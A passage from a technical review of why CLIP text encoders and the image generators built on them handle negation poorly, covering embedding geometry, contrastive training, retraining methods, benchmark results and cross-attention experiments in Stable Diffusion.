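It does so only if β is zero or more. Suppose cat pictures score at least 0.28 for "a cat" and all others at most 0.20. For the opposite vector, β is −0.28 and δ is 0.08, so β + δ is −0.20, which satisfies the bound. The unstated premise is that β cannot be negative, but neither cosine similarity nor ranking requires that. The paper also describes CLIP's space as one where a single similarity threshold can tell whether a picture belongs to a concept. If such a threshold separates cats from everything else with some margin, the opposite vector does so with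 the same margin.

The proof also requires many pictures whose embeddings are nearly perpendicular to one another. Kang and colleagues cite evidence that CLIP's embeddings cluster in part of the space, so this condition may not hold. If γ stays at 0.25 as the number of pictures grows, the bound approaches √0.25 = 0.5 instead of zero, so β could be positive.

The level of the scores does matter when CLIP has to choose between captions. For the photograph without a dog, "a dog" scores 0.18 and the opposite vector, $-t_X$, scores −0.18, so CLIP would wrongly choose "a dog". A component shared by all pictures could correct this. Suppose every photograph has a component of 0.44 along a direction *u* perpendicular to $t_X$, and "no dog" has the vector $-0.6\,t_X+0.8\,u$. For the photograph without a dog, "no dog" then scores −0.108 + 0.352 = 0.244, which is higher than the 0.18 for "a dog". For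 the photograph with a dog, "no dog" scores −0.18 + 0.352 = 0.172, which is lower than the 0.30 for "a dog". These numbers are invented, but they show that one vector can also include a threshold.

### What contrastive training rewards

In *Know-Thy-Not*, Kim and colleagues focus on what training can produce. They model an image embedding as a sum of perpendicular concept directions. Each concept has a weight α, which is positive if the image shows the concept and zero otherwise. A text embedding has a coefficient β for each concept, which can be negative. For the query "a cat without a dog", they compare a photograph of a cat with one whose embedding differs only by an added dog component:

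$$\text{score(cat)}-\text{score(cat and dog)}=-\alpha_{\text{dog}}\,\beta_{\text{dog}}$$

The right photograph ranks first only if $\beta_{\text{dog}}$ is negative. Kim and colleagues call this rejection, as opposed to ignoring the dog. Their lemma describes a single-vector solution, with a negative coefficient for the excluded concept, rather than ruling one out.

They then argue that training never produces that coefficient. Their objective is the dot product of the query's embedding with the average embedding of its matching images. None of these images shows a dog, so the average has no dog component and $\beta_{\text{dog}}$ adds nothing to the objective. Since the query's vector must have length 1, a nonzero $\beta_{\text{dog}}$ would leave less length for the components that raise the objective, so its best value is exactly zero.

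This objective covers only matching pairs, while CLIP's loss also pushes a text away from the other images in its batch. For the part of the loss that picks an image for a text, gradient descent moves the text vector, apart from the constraint on its length, in the direction

$$\frac1\tau\Big(v_{\text{own}}-\sum_j p_j v_j\Big)$$

where $v_{\text{own}}$ is the matching image and $p_j$ is the probability CLIP gives to image *j*. Suppose CLIP gives the matching cat photograph 70% and a photograph of a cat and a dog 30%, and the second has a dog weight of 0.5. Along the dog direction, the bracket is 0 − 0.3 × 0.5 = −0.15. The update therefore pushes $\beta_{\text{dog}}$ below zero. The premise that rules out a negative coefficient is the omission of wrong pairs, and that is not a reasonable description of contrastive training.

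The push may still be too weak to teach negation. It occurs only when the batch contains pictures with dogs that CLIP finds hard to distinguish from the right one, and it also affects captions that never mention dogs. The loss can even push in the wrong direction. The supplement to *Is CLIP ideal?* notes that "an image without a turtle" also describes any other image in the batch that has no turtle, yet the loss treats all of those as wrong answers. Kang and colleagues therefore included both a visible object and an absent one in every negated caption in their own training data.

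Kim and colleagues warn that training on contrasting captions can teach a generic offset, because "without" appears in every negated example while any particular excluded object appears in few. They approximate a text embedding as a sum of one vector per token. This assumption largely determines their conclusion, since in a plain sum "dog" contributes the same vector after "with" and after "without". CLIP's encoder mixes information between tokens, so it could learn more than a generic offset, but ConCLIP's negated captions do collapse to a single point, as the approximation would predict.

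Their last argument concerns corrections made after training. Aggarwal and colleagues, in *Seeing What’s Not There* (2026), remove the excluded concept's direction from the query:

$$t\;\leftarrow\;t-\lambda\,(t\cdot e_{\text{dog}})\,e_{\text{dog}}$$

Here $e_{\text{dog}}$ is the unit vector for "dog". The formula multiplies the dog coefficient by 1 − λ, so λ = 1 makes it exactly zero, and λ = 1.5 turns a coefficient of 0.4 into −0.2. Kim and colleagues treat zero as the limit for any method that changes only the text vector, but that limit comes from the choice of λ.

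A query with a coefficient of zero for dogs can also rank photographs without dogs higher, although the lemma suggests otherwise. The vectors for the lemma's two photographs cannot both have length 1, because adding a dog component to a unit vector means shrinking the rest to keep that length. If cat and dog are perpendicular axes, a cat alone might be (1, 0) and a cat with a dog (0.71, 0.71). The query (1, 0) has no dog component, but it scores them 1 and 0.71 and so ranks them correctly. This may partly explain why removal helped CLIP on COCO-Confusion, Kim and colleagues' retrieval test, even though every wrong photograph there also shows the wanted object.

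### Penalties and combined vectors

Know-Thy-Not removes the excluded direction from the query and then subtracts a separate penalty based on the image. For one wanted concept, the penalty reduces to

$$p(v)=\sigma\big(50\,(v\cdot e_{\text{dog}}-v\cdot e_{\text{cat}})\big)-\tfrac14,\qquad \sigma(a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}$$

so it grows as the photograph matches "dog" better than "cat". Across nine encoders, the full method's mean average precision on COCO-Confusion was between 81.6% and 87.1%. For queries with two wanted objects and one excluded object, CLIP scored 60.5%, removal 70.8% and the full method 75.2%. On ordinary COCO searches, where few photographs show both the wanted and the excluded object, the gain was smaller. The right image was among the first five for 57.9% of negated queries with CLIP, 58.3% with removal and 62.0% with the full method.

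Kim and colleagues attribute the gain from the penalty to a second dimension of scoring that no single embedding could provide. But σ always increases with its input, so the penalty alone ranks photographs exactly as the single vector $e_{\text{cat}}-e_{\text{dog}}$ would. Their main experiments do not test a text vector with a negative coefficient, so they cannot show that a separate penalty is necessary.

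*Negation Matters* (Pokhrel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) also subtracts a penalty of up to 0.45 times the image's similarity to the excluded concept. When that similarity is positive, the entire score equals the dot product of the image embedding with one combined vector.

### One vector for the whole prompt

The opposite of the vector for "a dog" contains no information about the rest of a prompt. For "a cat without a dog", a natural candidate is the vector $t_{\text{cat}}-\lambda\,t_{\text{dog}}$. The invented similarities below show how the choice of λ affects the ranking.

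| Photograph | "a cat" | "a dog" | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.50 |
| cat and dog | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.03 | −0.81 |
| empty beach | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.02 | −0.46 |

"A cat" alone ranks the photograph with both animals first. With an exclusion strength of λ = 1, the photograph of only the cat ranks first. With λ = 4, the empty beach ranks first, because a cat looks more like a dog than a beach does. One vector can therefore express both parts of the prompt, but only if the exclusion has a suitable strength.

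Tests on real photographs support this. Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues claim that negation needs more than one point, but their method builds a single vector from the embeddings of the wanted and excluded parts. With this vector, the right image was among the first five results for 55.1% of negated COCO queries, up from 47.9% and about the same as CLIP's 54.8% on the affirmative versions. The steered encoder that Sammani and colleagues tested also outputs one vector per query, and it improved results on queries that name both a wanted and an unwanted object.

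If concepts are perpendicular, the squares of their coefficients in a unit vector can add up to at most 1, which limits how many concepts the vector can strongly include or exclude. A coefficient of 0.8 for the wanted object leaves 0.36, enough for one exclusion at −0.6, four at −0.3 or 36 at −0.1. Kim and colleagues use this constraint to show that no vector can strongly penalise every absent concept. Most prompts exclude only one or two things, so the constraint matters mainly for long lists of exclusions.

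The same additive model cannot express some logical relations, such as "either a cat or a dog, but not both". The dog coefficient must be negative for a picture of only a cat to outrank one with both animals, but positive for a picture of only a dog to outrank one with neither. "A cat but not a dog" involves no such conflict.

### Generators that read a sequence of vectors

All these arguments concern the dot product of one text vector with one image vector. An image generator does not use that dot product to draw, so a limit on ranking by dot product does not limit what the generator can draw. Even the single CLIP vector in FLUX.1 enters a network that can respond to small differences in complicated ways.

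A vector that ranks pictures well may be useless as a prompt, because generators learn from the embeddings of ordinary captions, and the opposite of the embedding for "a dog" may resemble none of them. Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues tested their vector in GALIP, a generator that takes a single text embedding, and left generators that use token embeddings for future work.

A sequence can also represent the cat, the dog and the exclusion in different vectors, so they don't have to fit into one. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) cites a proof that some similarity scores computed from several vectors per document can be approximated with single vectors only if those vectors are very large.

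But using more vectors does not guarantee that the exclusion has an effect. Kang and colleagues propose replacing cosine similarity with a method that compares every text token with every image patch and feeds the resulting grid to a small trained network. When Alshehri and colleagues tested this method on single negations, it chose the right caption 55.7% of the time, compared with 58.0% for plain CLIP with a slightly different image encoder.

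The geometry allows the token embeddings for "a man without glasses" to mark the glasses as excluded. But CLIP's loss uses only the final vector of the end-of-text token, so training never directly optimized the final vectors for "without" and "glasses" to do this.

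## Why training teaches CLIP to ignore negation, and what retraining changes

CLIP's embedding space can contain vectors that rank pictures by what they lack, so CLIP probably fails to produce them mainly because of how it was trained. Web captions rarely mention what a picture lacks, and CLIP's loss seldom penalizes the encoder for ignoring the negations that do occur. Several groups have retrained the text encoder on captions with more negation. The retrained encoders improve clearly on some tests and hardly at all on others, and some of them make Stable Diffusion more likely to leave out what a prompt excludes.

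### Captions rarely mention what is absent

OpenAI never released CLIP's training captions, so in *Know "No" Better*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) counted negation words in LAION-400M, a public collection used to train many OpenCLIP models. Of its 414 million captions, 2.91 million (0.70%) contain a negation. The share is 0.75% in DataComp-1B and 0.93% in LAION-2B, two larger collections.

Many of these negations have nothing to do with what the picture shows or leaves out. For example, one caption is about a rib recipe that cooks will not fail with, and another is about changing a car battery without losing settings.

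The scarcity of negated captions does not fully explain why CLIP learns to ignore negation. LAION-400M has about 13 times as many negated captions as the 229,000 pairs that Park, Lee and colleagues later used to retrain CLIP, which had a clear effect on some tests. At a rate of 0.7%, each of CLIP's batches of 32,768 pairs would contain about 230 negated captions. What CLIP learns from them also depends on whether they describe the picture and what else is in the batch.

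### Why content words are enough for a low loss

Suppose a batch contains a photograph with the caption "a dog without a collar". The encoder has to match the two and reject 32,767 other captions, most of them about unrelated things. The word "dog" is nearly enough to do this. Ignoring "without" would noticeably raise the loss only if the batch also held a similar dog with a collar, or a caption describing one. Sammani and colleagues note that even very large batches rarely contain such a contrast. If exactly one of CLIP's 400 million captions were the affirmative counterpart, "a dog with a collar", about one random batch in 12,000 would include it.

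Experiments with word order support this account. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) shuffled the words in captions, turning "the grass is eating the horse" into "eating the grass horse the". Most of the models they tested, including CLIP, found the right photographs almost as often as with the original captions. When CLIP had to choose between a phrase such as "the crouched cat and the open door" and the same phrase with the adjectives swapped, it was right only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They argue that because contrastive training is a form of retrieval, a model can lower its loss through the shortcut of treating a caption as an unordered bag of words.

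The bag-of-words experiments did not test negation. A bag of words can still contain "without", but it doesn't record that "without" applies to "collar". That fits the finding that a probe can detect negation in CLIP's vectors even though negation hardly affects how CLIP matches text to images.

A control experiment in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* tested the effect of ordinary training more directly by training CLIP further on CC12M, a collection of about 10 million image-caption pairs. In searches with negated captions, the share with the right photograph among the first five results rose from 48.0% to 54.5%. But accuracy fell from 39.2% to 34.7% on questions with four captions that differ in what they affirm or deny. Accuracy on these questions also did not improve with larger models, from ViT-B to ViT-L or ViT-H.

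### Retraining with false captions

One remedy is to add the missing contrasts to the batch as wrong answers, called hard negatives. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained NegCLIP this way, adding a copy of each caption with its words in a different order and photographs that closely resemble those already in the batch. They used CLIP's usual loss with these extra wrong answers. The "Neg" in NegCLIP refers to hard negatives, not negation. Sammani and colleagues say its training data also covers negation, but the original description mentions only reordered captions and similar images.

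CoN-CLIP (called ConCLIP in earlier sections) applies the idea to negation. To build its training data, Singh and colleagues had the language model PaLM-2 split each caption into a subject and its details, then negate one of the details. "A woman walks her dog on the beach" becomes "A woman walks on the beach without her dog". They also paired each negated caption with a distractor image that roughly fits it. If the original caption is "a building in the sunset", the distractor shows a building but no sunset.

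Write $I_i$ and $C_i$ for a photograph and its true caption, $C'_i$ for the negated caption, $I'_i$ for the distractor image and *s* for cosine similarity. In a batch of *M* items, the first of three loss terms is

$$L_1=-\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log\frac{e^{s(I_i,C_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j}\left(e^{s(I_i,C_j)/\tau}+e^{s(I_i,C'_j)/\tau}\right)}$$

so each photograph must pick its true caption from all the true and negated ones. The second term has each true caption pick its photograph from all the photographs and distractors. The third has each distractor pick its negated caption from all the captions. CoN-CLIP minimizes the average of the three and trains only the text encoder.

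In the first term, a negated caption is always a wrong answer, so the model can learn the shortcut of giving every caption with a negation a low score. That shortcut is also enough to pass the CC-Neg test. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (2024) makes this objection to hard negatives in general. Its benchmark adds hard positives, which are reworded captions that are still true. Including them lowered plain CLIP's performance by 12.9% and that of encoders trained on hard negatives by up to 38.7%, while people scored 99%.

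CoN-CLIP's third term should discourage the shortcut, because if all negated captions had the same vector, the model could only guess which of the 256 in a batch matched a given distractor. Yet *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* found the collapse mentioned earlier when it tested short templates such as "not X". These differ a lot from most CC-Neg captions, so the collapse may mainly affect wording that CoN-CLIP did not see in training.

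### Retraining with true negated captions

The other approach is to show the encoder negated captions that are correct. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* does this with two datasets built from CC12M photographs. The language model LLaMA 3.1 proposed objects that would fit each photograph but weren't mentioned in its caption. An object detector checked that they were absent, and LLaMA wrote them into new captions. The first dataset has three such captions per image, about 30 million in total. The second has four captions per image, one true and three false, or about 40 million.

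The training objective combines the usual contrastive loss on the first dataset with a multiple-choice loss on the second:

$$L=\alpha L_{\text{CLIP}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{MCQ}}$$

The multiple-choice term raises the true caption's score relative to the three false ones for the same picture. With α = 1, which leaves this term out, accuracy on four-caption questions was 47.3%, and 58.5% of ordinary searches returned the right photograph in the first five results. With α = 0.99, which gives the term a weight of 1%, accuracy rose to 54.4%, but the share of searches that succeeded fell to 54.2%.

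NegationCLIP uses far less data and trains the text encoder with the ordinary contrastive loss. Park, Lee and colleagues used a language model to pick an object likely to appear in a COCO photograph, checked with a vision-language model that it was absent, and added its absence to the caption. This produced 147,000 image-caption pairs. They made another 82,000 from "no" answers to questions about photographs, which let the captions negate actions and attributes as well as objects.

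Retraining works better when the absent objects in the training captions are plausible rather than randomly chosen. For ViT-B/32, accuracy on VALSE's "there is" and "there are no" captions was 80.2% with plausible objects and 73.8% with random ones. The likely reason is that "a street with no whales" describes every street in the batch, so it doesn't help the model tell them apart as "a street with no cars" does.

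With ViT-L/14, the encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.x, 8 of the 13 points that NegationCLIP gained on VALSE came from more training on COCO, not from the negated captions. Accuracy was 66.9% before retraining, 74.9% after training on COCO photographs with their original captions, and 79.6% after training on the same photographs with negated captions. With ViT-B/32, the original captions lowered accuracy by almost three points, so the entire gain came from the negated ones. ViT-L/14 improved only slightly on a test with portraits, in which it chose between a caption that affirmed an attribute, such as glasses, and one that denied it. Its average accuracy over 40 attributes rose from 60.8% to 64.0%.

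*TNG-CLIP* generates its negated captions during training, so they change every epoch. For each photograph, it finds the most similar one in the batch and picks a noun that appears in that photograph's caption but not in the original caption. It inserts the noun into one of 46 templates, such as "{caption} without any {object} in sight". It also gives each photograph a caption that negates the whole content of an unrelated picture. Generating these captions adds only about 2.5% to training time, but the method never checks the photographs themselves, so an object may be visible even though the original caption doesn't mention it.

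The text-to-image half of the loss trains the model as usual to match each of an image's three captions to its photograph, but the image-to-text half assigns every photograph a random caption. All the useful matching information therefore comes from the text-to-image half. When each photograph's target was its original caption instead, the share of negated searches with the right photograph in the first five results fell from 61.1% to 45.3%. *TNG-CLIP* attributes the benefit of the random captions to less overfitting.

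Omni-NegCLIP, which Xu trained in the first six layers only, combines true and false negated captions.

### An add-on that leaves CLIP unchanged

CLIPGlasses, from *Not Just What's There*, keeps CLIP's weights fixed and changes how it scores a match. A module called Lens reads vectors from the text encoder's first three layers and its final output, and predicts the embedding of the excluded concept. In training, its target is CLIP's own embedding of a sentence such as "This image shows a dog". A second module, Frame, sets a strength λ between 0 and 1. The score is then

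$$S=S_{\text{CLIP}}-\lambda\,\max(S_{\text{excluded}},0)$$

where the penalty applies only if a small classifier detects a negation. The two modules learn separately at first, with a contrastive loss for Frame, and then together.

After training on CC-Neg, CLIPGlasses scored 96.6% on that benchmark, against 99.7% for CoN-CLIP, but did better on NegBench's four-caption questions (34.5% against 25.7%). It also stayed within a point of plain CLIP on ordinary image classification, where CoN-CLIP lost up to three points. However, CLIPGlasses in its current form doesn't help image generation, because a generator would still receive CLIP's original vectors.

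### How better scores can coexist with failed negation

The table compares ViT-B/32 encoders. CLIP-NegFull and NegCLIP-NegFull are CLIP and NegCLIP after training on both of NegBench's datasets. The judge column comes from Sammani and colleagues, whose CLIP-CC12M appears to be the same encoder as CLIP-NegFull. The other columns come from Alshehri and colleagues.

| Encoder | Negated search, right photo in first five (%) | Four captions (%) | "X" or "no X" for one photo (%) | Judge accepts first result (%) | AUC for "no X" (%) |
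|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 48.0 | 39.3 | 58.0 | 40.3 | 11.2 |
| CoN-CLIP | 48.3 | 25.7 | 67.7 | 41.6 | 17.2 |
| NegCLIP | 64.4 | 28.7 | 66.0 | 53.1 | 9.3 |
| CLIP-NegFull | 51.9 | 54.5 | 73.7 | 43.8 | 12.7 |
| NegCLIP-NegFull | 67.1 | 56.2 | 77.3 | not tested | 10.9 |
| NegationCLIP | 65.8 | 31.0 | 76.3 | not tested | 19.0 |

On NegBench's own measures, shown in the first two columns, NegationCLIP gains almost 18 points on search but loses eight on the four-caption questions. Only the two encoders that trained on four-caption questions improved on them, which suggests that practice with the format accounts for some of the gain. Scores on these questions also vary with the set-up. *TNG-CLIP* reports 52.5% for its own encoder and 16.3% for plain CLIP, but plain CLIP scores 39% in the table, so the size of TNG-CLIP's improvement is uncertain.

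NegBench's search queries describe a scene and mention one absent object, as in "The kitchen is clean and empty, with no person in sight". An encoder can score higher by finding more kitchens, even if it ignores the negation. The benchmark also labels only one photograph per query as correct, so an equally suitable kitchen counts as a miss. Sammani and colleagues avoid this labelling problem by using a vision-language model to judge each result directly. By this measure, only NegCLIP is much better than CLIP.

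Even NegCLIP's lead comes from finding the wanted content more often. Its first result showed that content for 62.0% of queries, compared with 47.2% for CLIP. When the first result did show the wanted content, it left out the excluded object 85.6% of the time for NegCLIP and 85.4% for CLIP. That rate was about 88% for both CLIP-NegFull and CoN-CLIP, so training on negation seems to have helped slightly with exclusion. Much of NegCLIP's advantage probably comes from its training on COCO captions, since the test searches COCO photographs. NegCLIP did not clearly outperform CLIP on SimpleNeg's shorter queries, scoring 46.0% to CLIP's 44.9%.

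CoN-CLIP did much worse on those short queries, at 30.7%. For "a kitchen with no fridge", it returned pictures of a toilet. On NegBench's longer queries, it found the wanted content exactly as often as CLIP did, which also suggests that its poor performance on the short ones depends on the wording.

The last column gives results from the earlier ranking test for "no X". Every retrained encoder scores between 9.3% and 19.0%, below the 50% expected by chance. But when given a single photograph, the same encoders choose correctly between "X" and "no X" 66% to 77% of the time, compared with 58% for CLIP.

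These results are compatible because the two tests compare different things. Take the two invented photographs from the earlier example, and suppose retraining adds 0.010 to the score of "no dog" for both:

| Photograph | "a dog" | "no dog" before | "no dog" after |
|---|---|---|---|
| with a dog | 0.300 | 0.279 | 0.289 |
| without a dog | 0.180 | 0.177 | 0.187 |

Both photographs now get the right caption, so accuracy on this test rises from 50% to 100%. But a search for "no dog" still ranks the photograph with the dog first, because adding the same amount to both photographs' scores doesn't change their order. Retraining can therefore correct the choice between captions without making a negated caption score higher on pictures that lack the object than on pictures that contain it.

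The ranking test is hard because it uses a bare "no X", while most of the retraining captions describe a whole scene. Retraining may still have taught the encoders something, but the test rules out that they now treat "no" as a reversal. The steering method described earlier has not been tested this way.

### Retrained encoders in image generators

Since these projects mostly kept CLIP's image encoder fixed, the retrained text encoder's vectors should stay fairly close to the originals. A generator can then use the new encoder without being retrained. Park, Lee and colleagues replaced the text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and both text encoders in SDXL. They generated five pictures for each of 107 prompts, such as "a man not wearing a hat" and "a dog not running", and checked each picture with a question-answering model. A picture counted as a success only if it showed the subject and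 left out what the prompt excluded.

| Generator | Original encoder | CoN-CLIP | NegationCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.295 | 0.243 | 0.449 |
| SDXL | 0.308 | not tested | 0.421 |

On general prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.4 had a TIFA score of 0.786 with its own encoder and 0.790 with NegationCLIP, so the new encoder is unlikely to avoid hats merely by ignoring more of the prompt. SDXL's score fell from 0.849 to 0.802, so part of its improvement may have come from omitting other content the prompt asked for.

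*TNG-CLIP* reports a larger test, with 2,000 prompts based on COCO captions and GPT-4o as the judge. It gives separate figures for how often the wanted scene was present and how often the excluded object was absent. The last column below, calculated from the other figures, is the share of pictures showing the wanted scene that also omitted the excluded object.

| Encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Both correct (%) | Scene present (%) | Object absent (%) | Object absent when scene is present (%) |
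|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 32.60 | 80.85 | 41.95 | 40 |
| CoN-CLIP | 28.40 | 46.25 | 72.50 | 61 |
| TNG-CLIP | 45.65 | 75.80 | 63.05 | 60 |
| plain ViT-B/32 with an adapter | 28.25 | 45.65 | 67.25 | 62 |

CoN-CLIP left out the excluded object most often, but more than half of its pictures did not show the requested scene. A missing object alone is weak evidence that an encoder represents negation. The encoder in the last row had no training on negation, yet it omitted the excluded object in 67% of pictures, apparently because it conveyed less of everything in the prompt. It is a smaller CLIP encoder with an adapter that imitates the original encoder's output, presumably with some loss of detail.

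The TNG-CLIP results are more convincing. The rate at which images left out the excluded object rose by 21 points, while the score for the wanted scene fell by only five. But *TNG-CLIP* does not report results for affirmative versions of the same prompts, such as "a kitchen with people" for "a kitchen without people". These would show whether a generator using the retrained encoder still draws the object when the prompt asks for it.

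Changing the text vector also helped in GALIP, a single-embedding generator. Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues report that their combined vector gave up to 37% higher accuracy than the baselines on the same 107 prompts.

Both swap experiments left the generator's weights unchanged, so the improvement must come from the new vectors. The encoder therefore causes part of the problem, and the generator can already respond to better vectors. NegationCLIP eliminated about 22% of the failures in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 16% in SDXL, and TNG-CLIP eliminated 19% in Stable Diffusion 1.5. These figures are closer to a minimum than to an estimate of the encoder's full share, because the retrained encoders still handle negation poorly and the generators were trained on the old encoders' vectors.

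The encoder's share of the failures also depends heavily on the prompt. On ten prompts that ask for a realistic photo of a scene without a certain object, NegationCLIP raised Stable Diffusion's success rate from 20% to 94%. The encoder seems to have caused nearly all of the failures on these prompts, where little else in the scene suggests the object. But NegationCLIP still failed on "a city without buildings" and "a museum without exhibits". Park, Lee and colleagues suspect that generators were trained on few such pictures. *VSF* (2025), which proposes a different way to exclude content, also argues that a generator may draw strongly associated items even if its encoder represents the negation correctly. The encoder swaps cannot show whether the generator causes these failures, because no one has yet tried these prompts with an encoder known to represent the exclusion correctly.

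Retraining CLIP is also of limited use for generators that rely on T5. *VSF* notes that retraining methods need an encoder that learned by matching text with images, which T5 did not. In FLUX.1, a retrained CLIP encoder would change only the pooled embedding.

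## What the generator reads: word, end-of-text and padding vectors

Stable Diffusion leaves out more of what a prompt excludes when it uses a retrained text encoder, so the generator can respond to changes in its text vectors. But most measurements of how CLIP represents negation concern the pooled embedding, while Stable Diffusion 1.x uses the 77 token embeddings. Of these, only the end-of-text vector is closely related to the pooled embedding, and it may affect the generator differently from how it affects CLIP's similarity score. CLIP doesn't use the other 76 vectors to compute that score.

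### "A man without glasses", one position at a time

| Position | Token | Text that can affect its vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | start token | none |
| 1 | "a" | "a" |
| 2 | "man" | "a man" |
| 3 | "without" | "a man without" |
| 4 | "glasses" | the whole phrase |
| 5 | EOT | the whole phrase |
| 6 to 76 | padding | the whole phrase |

The causal mask keeps the exclusion out of the vector for "man". It also gives "without" the same vector in "a man without glasses" and "a man without a hat", so that vector can mark that an exclusion is coming, but not what the prompt excludes. Any information that the glasses should be absent has to be in the vector for "glasses" or in one of the 72 vectors after it. The padding vectors can contain it because CLIP's text encoder has no mask that keeps the prompt's meaning out of them, as *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024)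 points out.

Word vectors absorb earlier text. In *Token Merging for Training-Free Semantic Binding in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2024) encoded "a cat wearing sunglasses and a dog wearing a hat" and gave SDXL only the vector for "dog". The dogs it drew often wore sunglasses. So in the phrase "without glasses", the vector for "glasses" could contain something of "without". The example is not encouraging, though, because the prompt put the sunglasses on the cat. The "dog" vector had picked up an earlier object without reliably recording how the sentence used it.

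### What a value vector would have to contain

For one region of the picture, a cross-attention head outputs

$$o=\sum_i a_i\,W_V c_i,\qquad a_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i a_i=1$$

where $c_i$ is the embedding of token *i* and $a_i$ its attention weight. Suppose that moving the output along some direction *g* makes glasses more likely. The prompt's push towards glasses is then

$$g\cdot o=\sum_i a_i\,(r\cdot c_i),\qquad r=W_V^{\top}g$$

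Since no weight is negative, a token can push against glasses only if its own $r\cdot c_i$ is negative. Let $c_0$ be the vector for "glasses" in "a man with glasses", and $c_0+\delta$ its vector after "without". To subtract glasses, the change must satisfy

$$r\cdot\delta<-\,r\cdot c_0$$

One preceding word would have to outweigh everything "glasses" itself contributes along this direction. A smaller change only weakens the push towards glasses.

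In an invented example, "glasses" has a weight of 0.03 and an $r\cdot c$ of 4, while the EOT and padding together have a weight of 0.05 and an average $r\cdot c$ of 2. The total push is 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.22. If "without" halves the $r\cdot c$ for "glasses", the total falls to 0.16. If it leaves "glasses" unchanged, the average $r\cdot c$ for the EOT and padding has to fall from 2 to −2.4 to bring the total to zero.

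This arithmetic describes only one layer. The generator adds that layer's output to the region's features and processes them further, so later layers could learn that a "without" component beside a "glasses" component means bare eyes. But they would have to learn this from the few training captions that mention something absent.

A negation could also act through the keys, by reducing the weight on "glasses". An experiment by Yi and colleagues suggests that this has a limited effect in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They took the closing vectors (end-of-text and padding) from a second prompt and used them only for the keys, only for the values, or for both. A question-answering model then scored how well the pictures matched each prompt, from 0 to 1.

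| Vectors from the second prompt used for | Match with first prompt | Match with second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| keys only | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| values only | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| both | 0.33 | 0.44 |

Nearly all of the effect came through the values. Yi and colleagues attribute this to the start token, which receives so much of the attention weight that changing the other tokens' keys can redistribute only the small remainder.

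### Adding and subtracting token embeddings

Value vectors can contain negative content if someone puts it there. Hu and colleagues encoded "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a hat", then added the vectors for "hat" and its closing tokens to those for "dog" and its closing tokens. SDXL drew a dog with a hat. Subtracting vectors in the same way removed objects from the picture. The matrix $W_V$ is linear, so

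$$W_V(c_A-c_B)=W_Vc_A-W_Vc_B$$

and subtracting B before the generator runs also subtracts it from the value vector. The keys change too, so the weights may shift, but the pictures suggest that the generator copes with this.

They also report that the difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king" has a cosine of 0.998 with the difference between "woman" and "man". They give this value alongside a plot that reduces the vectors to a few dimensions. If they computed the cosine after that reduction, such a high value is much less remarkable than it would be in SDXL's 2,048 dimensions.

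The evidence for additivity consists mainly of example pictures, but it shows that a generator trained on ordinary captions can use vectors from which something has been subtracted. The problem with "a man without glasses" is therefore apparently that the encoder does not subtract the glasses when a prompt contains "without".

### Removing "glasses" from the vectors

In *Get What You Want, Not What You Don't*, Li, van de Weijer and colleagues (2024) tested which vectors cause glasses to appear in images generated from the prompt "a man without glasses". They encoded the prompt, set some of the resulting vectors to zero and generated images, mostly with Stable Diffusion 1.4.

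| Vectors set to zero | Glasses in the picture |
|---|---|
| none | yes |
| "glasses" | yes |
| EOT and padding | yes |
| "glasses", EOT and padding | no |

Either source alone is enough to produce the glasses. The two middle rows also indicate whether each source makes them more or less likely. If the closing vectors encoded an exclusion, removing the vector for "glasses" should have made the glasses disappear. If the vector for "glasses" encoded the exclusion after "without", removing the closing vectors should have made them disappear. The glasses appeared in both cases, so both sources seem to make them more likely despite the negation.

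This conclusion is tentative because Li and colleagues show the result on a few example pictures and give no success rates for the four conditions. They also note that plain "a man" often yields glasses, because many training photographs of men show glasses that the captions don't mention. Some of the glasses in the middle rows could therefore come from "man". As a control, zeroing the same vectors for "a man with glasses" would show whether "without" weakened either source.

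Zeroing a vector also leaves it with some attention weight, because a zero key gives a score of 0 and $e^0=1$. The vector takes up that weight while contributing nothing. The generator was not trained on such input, and Li and colleagues found that zeroing both sources often changed other parts of the picture.

Yi and colleagues ran a larger version with ordinary prompts, such as ones naming a color and an object, and the same question-answering score. The pictures scored 0.90 with all vectors intact. Zeroing the word vectors lowered the score to 0.75, and zeroing the closing vectors lowered it to 0.54. With random noise instead of zeros, the scores were 0.77 and 0.36. The closing vectors therefore matter more than the word vectors in this model, though the size of the drop when they are removed depends heavily on what replaces them.

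The closing vectors may matter most when a prompt asks for something unusual. *Magnet* (Zhuang, Hu and Gao, 2024) encoded phrases such as "blue apple", then replaced only the closing vectors with those from the phrase without its color. When the combination was unnatural, Stable Diffusion drew a realistic object without the color, even though the vectors for "blue" and "apple" still came from the full phrase. A bakery without bread is also unusual, so the closing vectors may need to encode the exclusion for it to have much effect. No one has reported this swap for a negated prompt.

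### Seventy-two nearly identical vectors

Li and colleagues found that the closing vectors are highly redundant. They arranged the vectors as the columns of a matrix and used its singular values to approximate it with a matrix of lower rank. The columns of a rank-*k* matrix are all combinations of *k* vectors. Across 100 images, an average rank of 7.83 was enough to reproduce the original picture almost exactly, with a structural similarity of 0.992 out of 1. For "White and black long coated puppy", a rank of 4 gave a similar-looking image.

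In another test, they replaced every word vector with a copy of one closing vector chosen at random, and the content of the pictures stayed similar. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *STEDiff* that a single EOT vector produces a picture much like the one from the full prompt.

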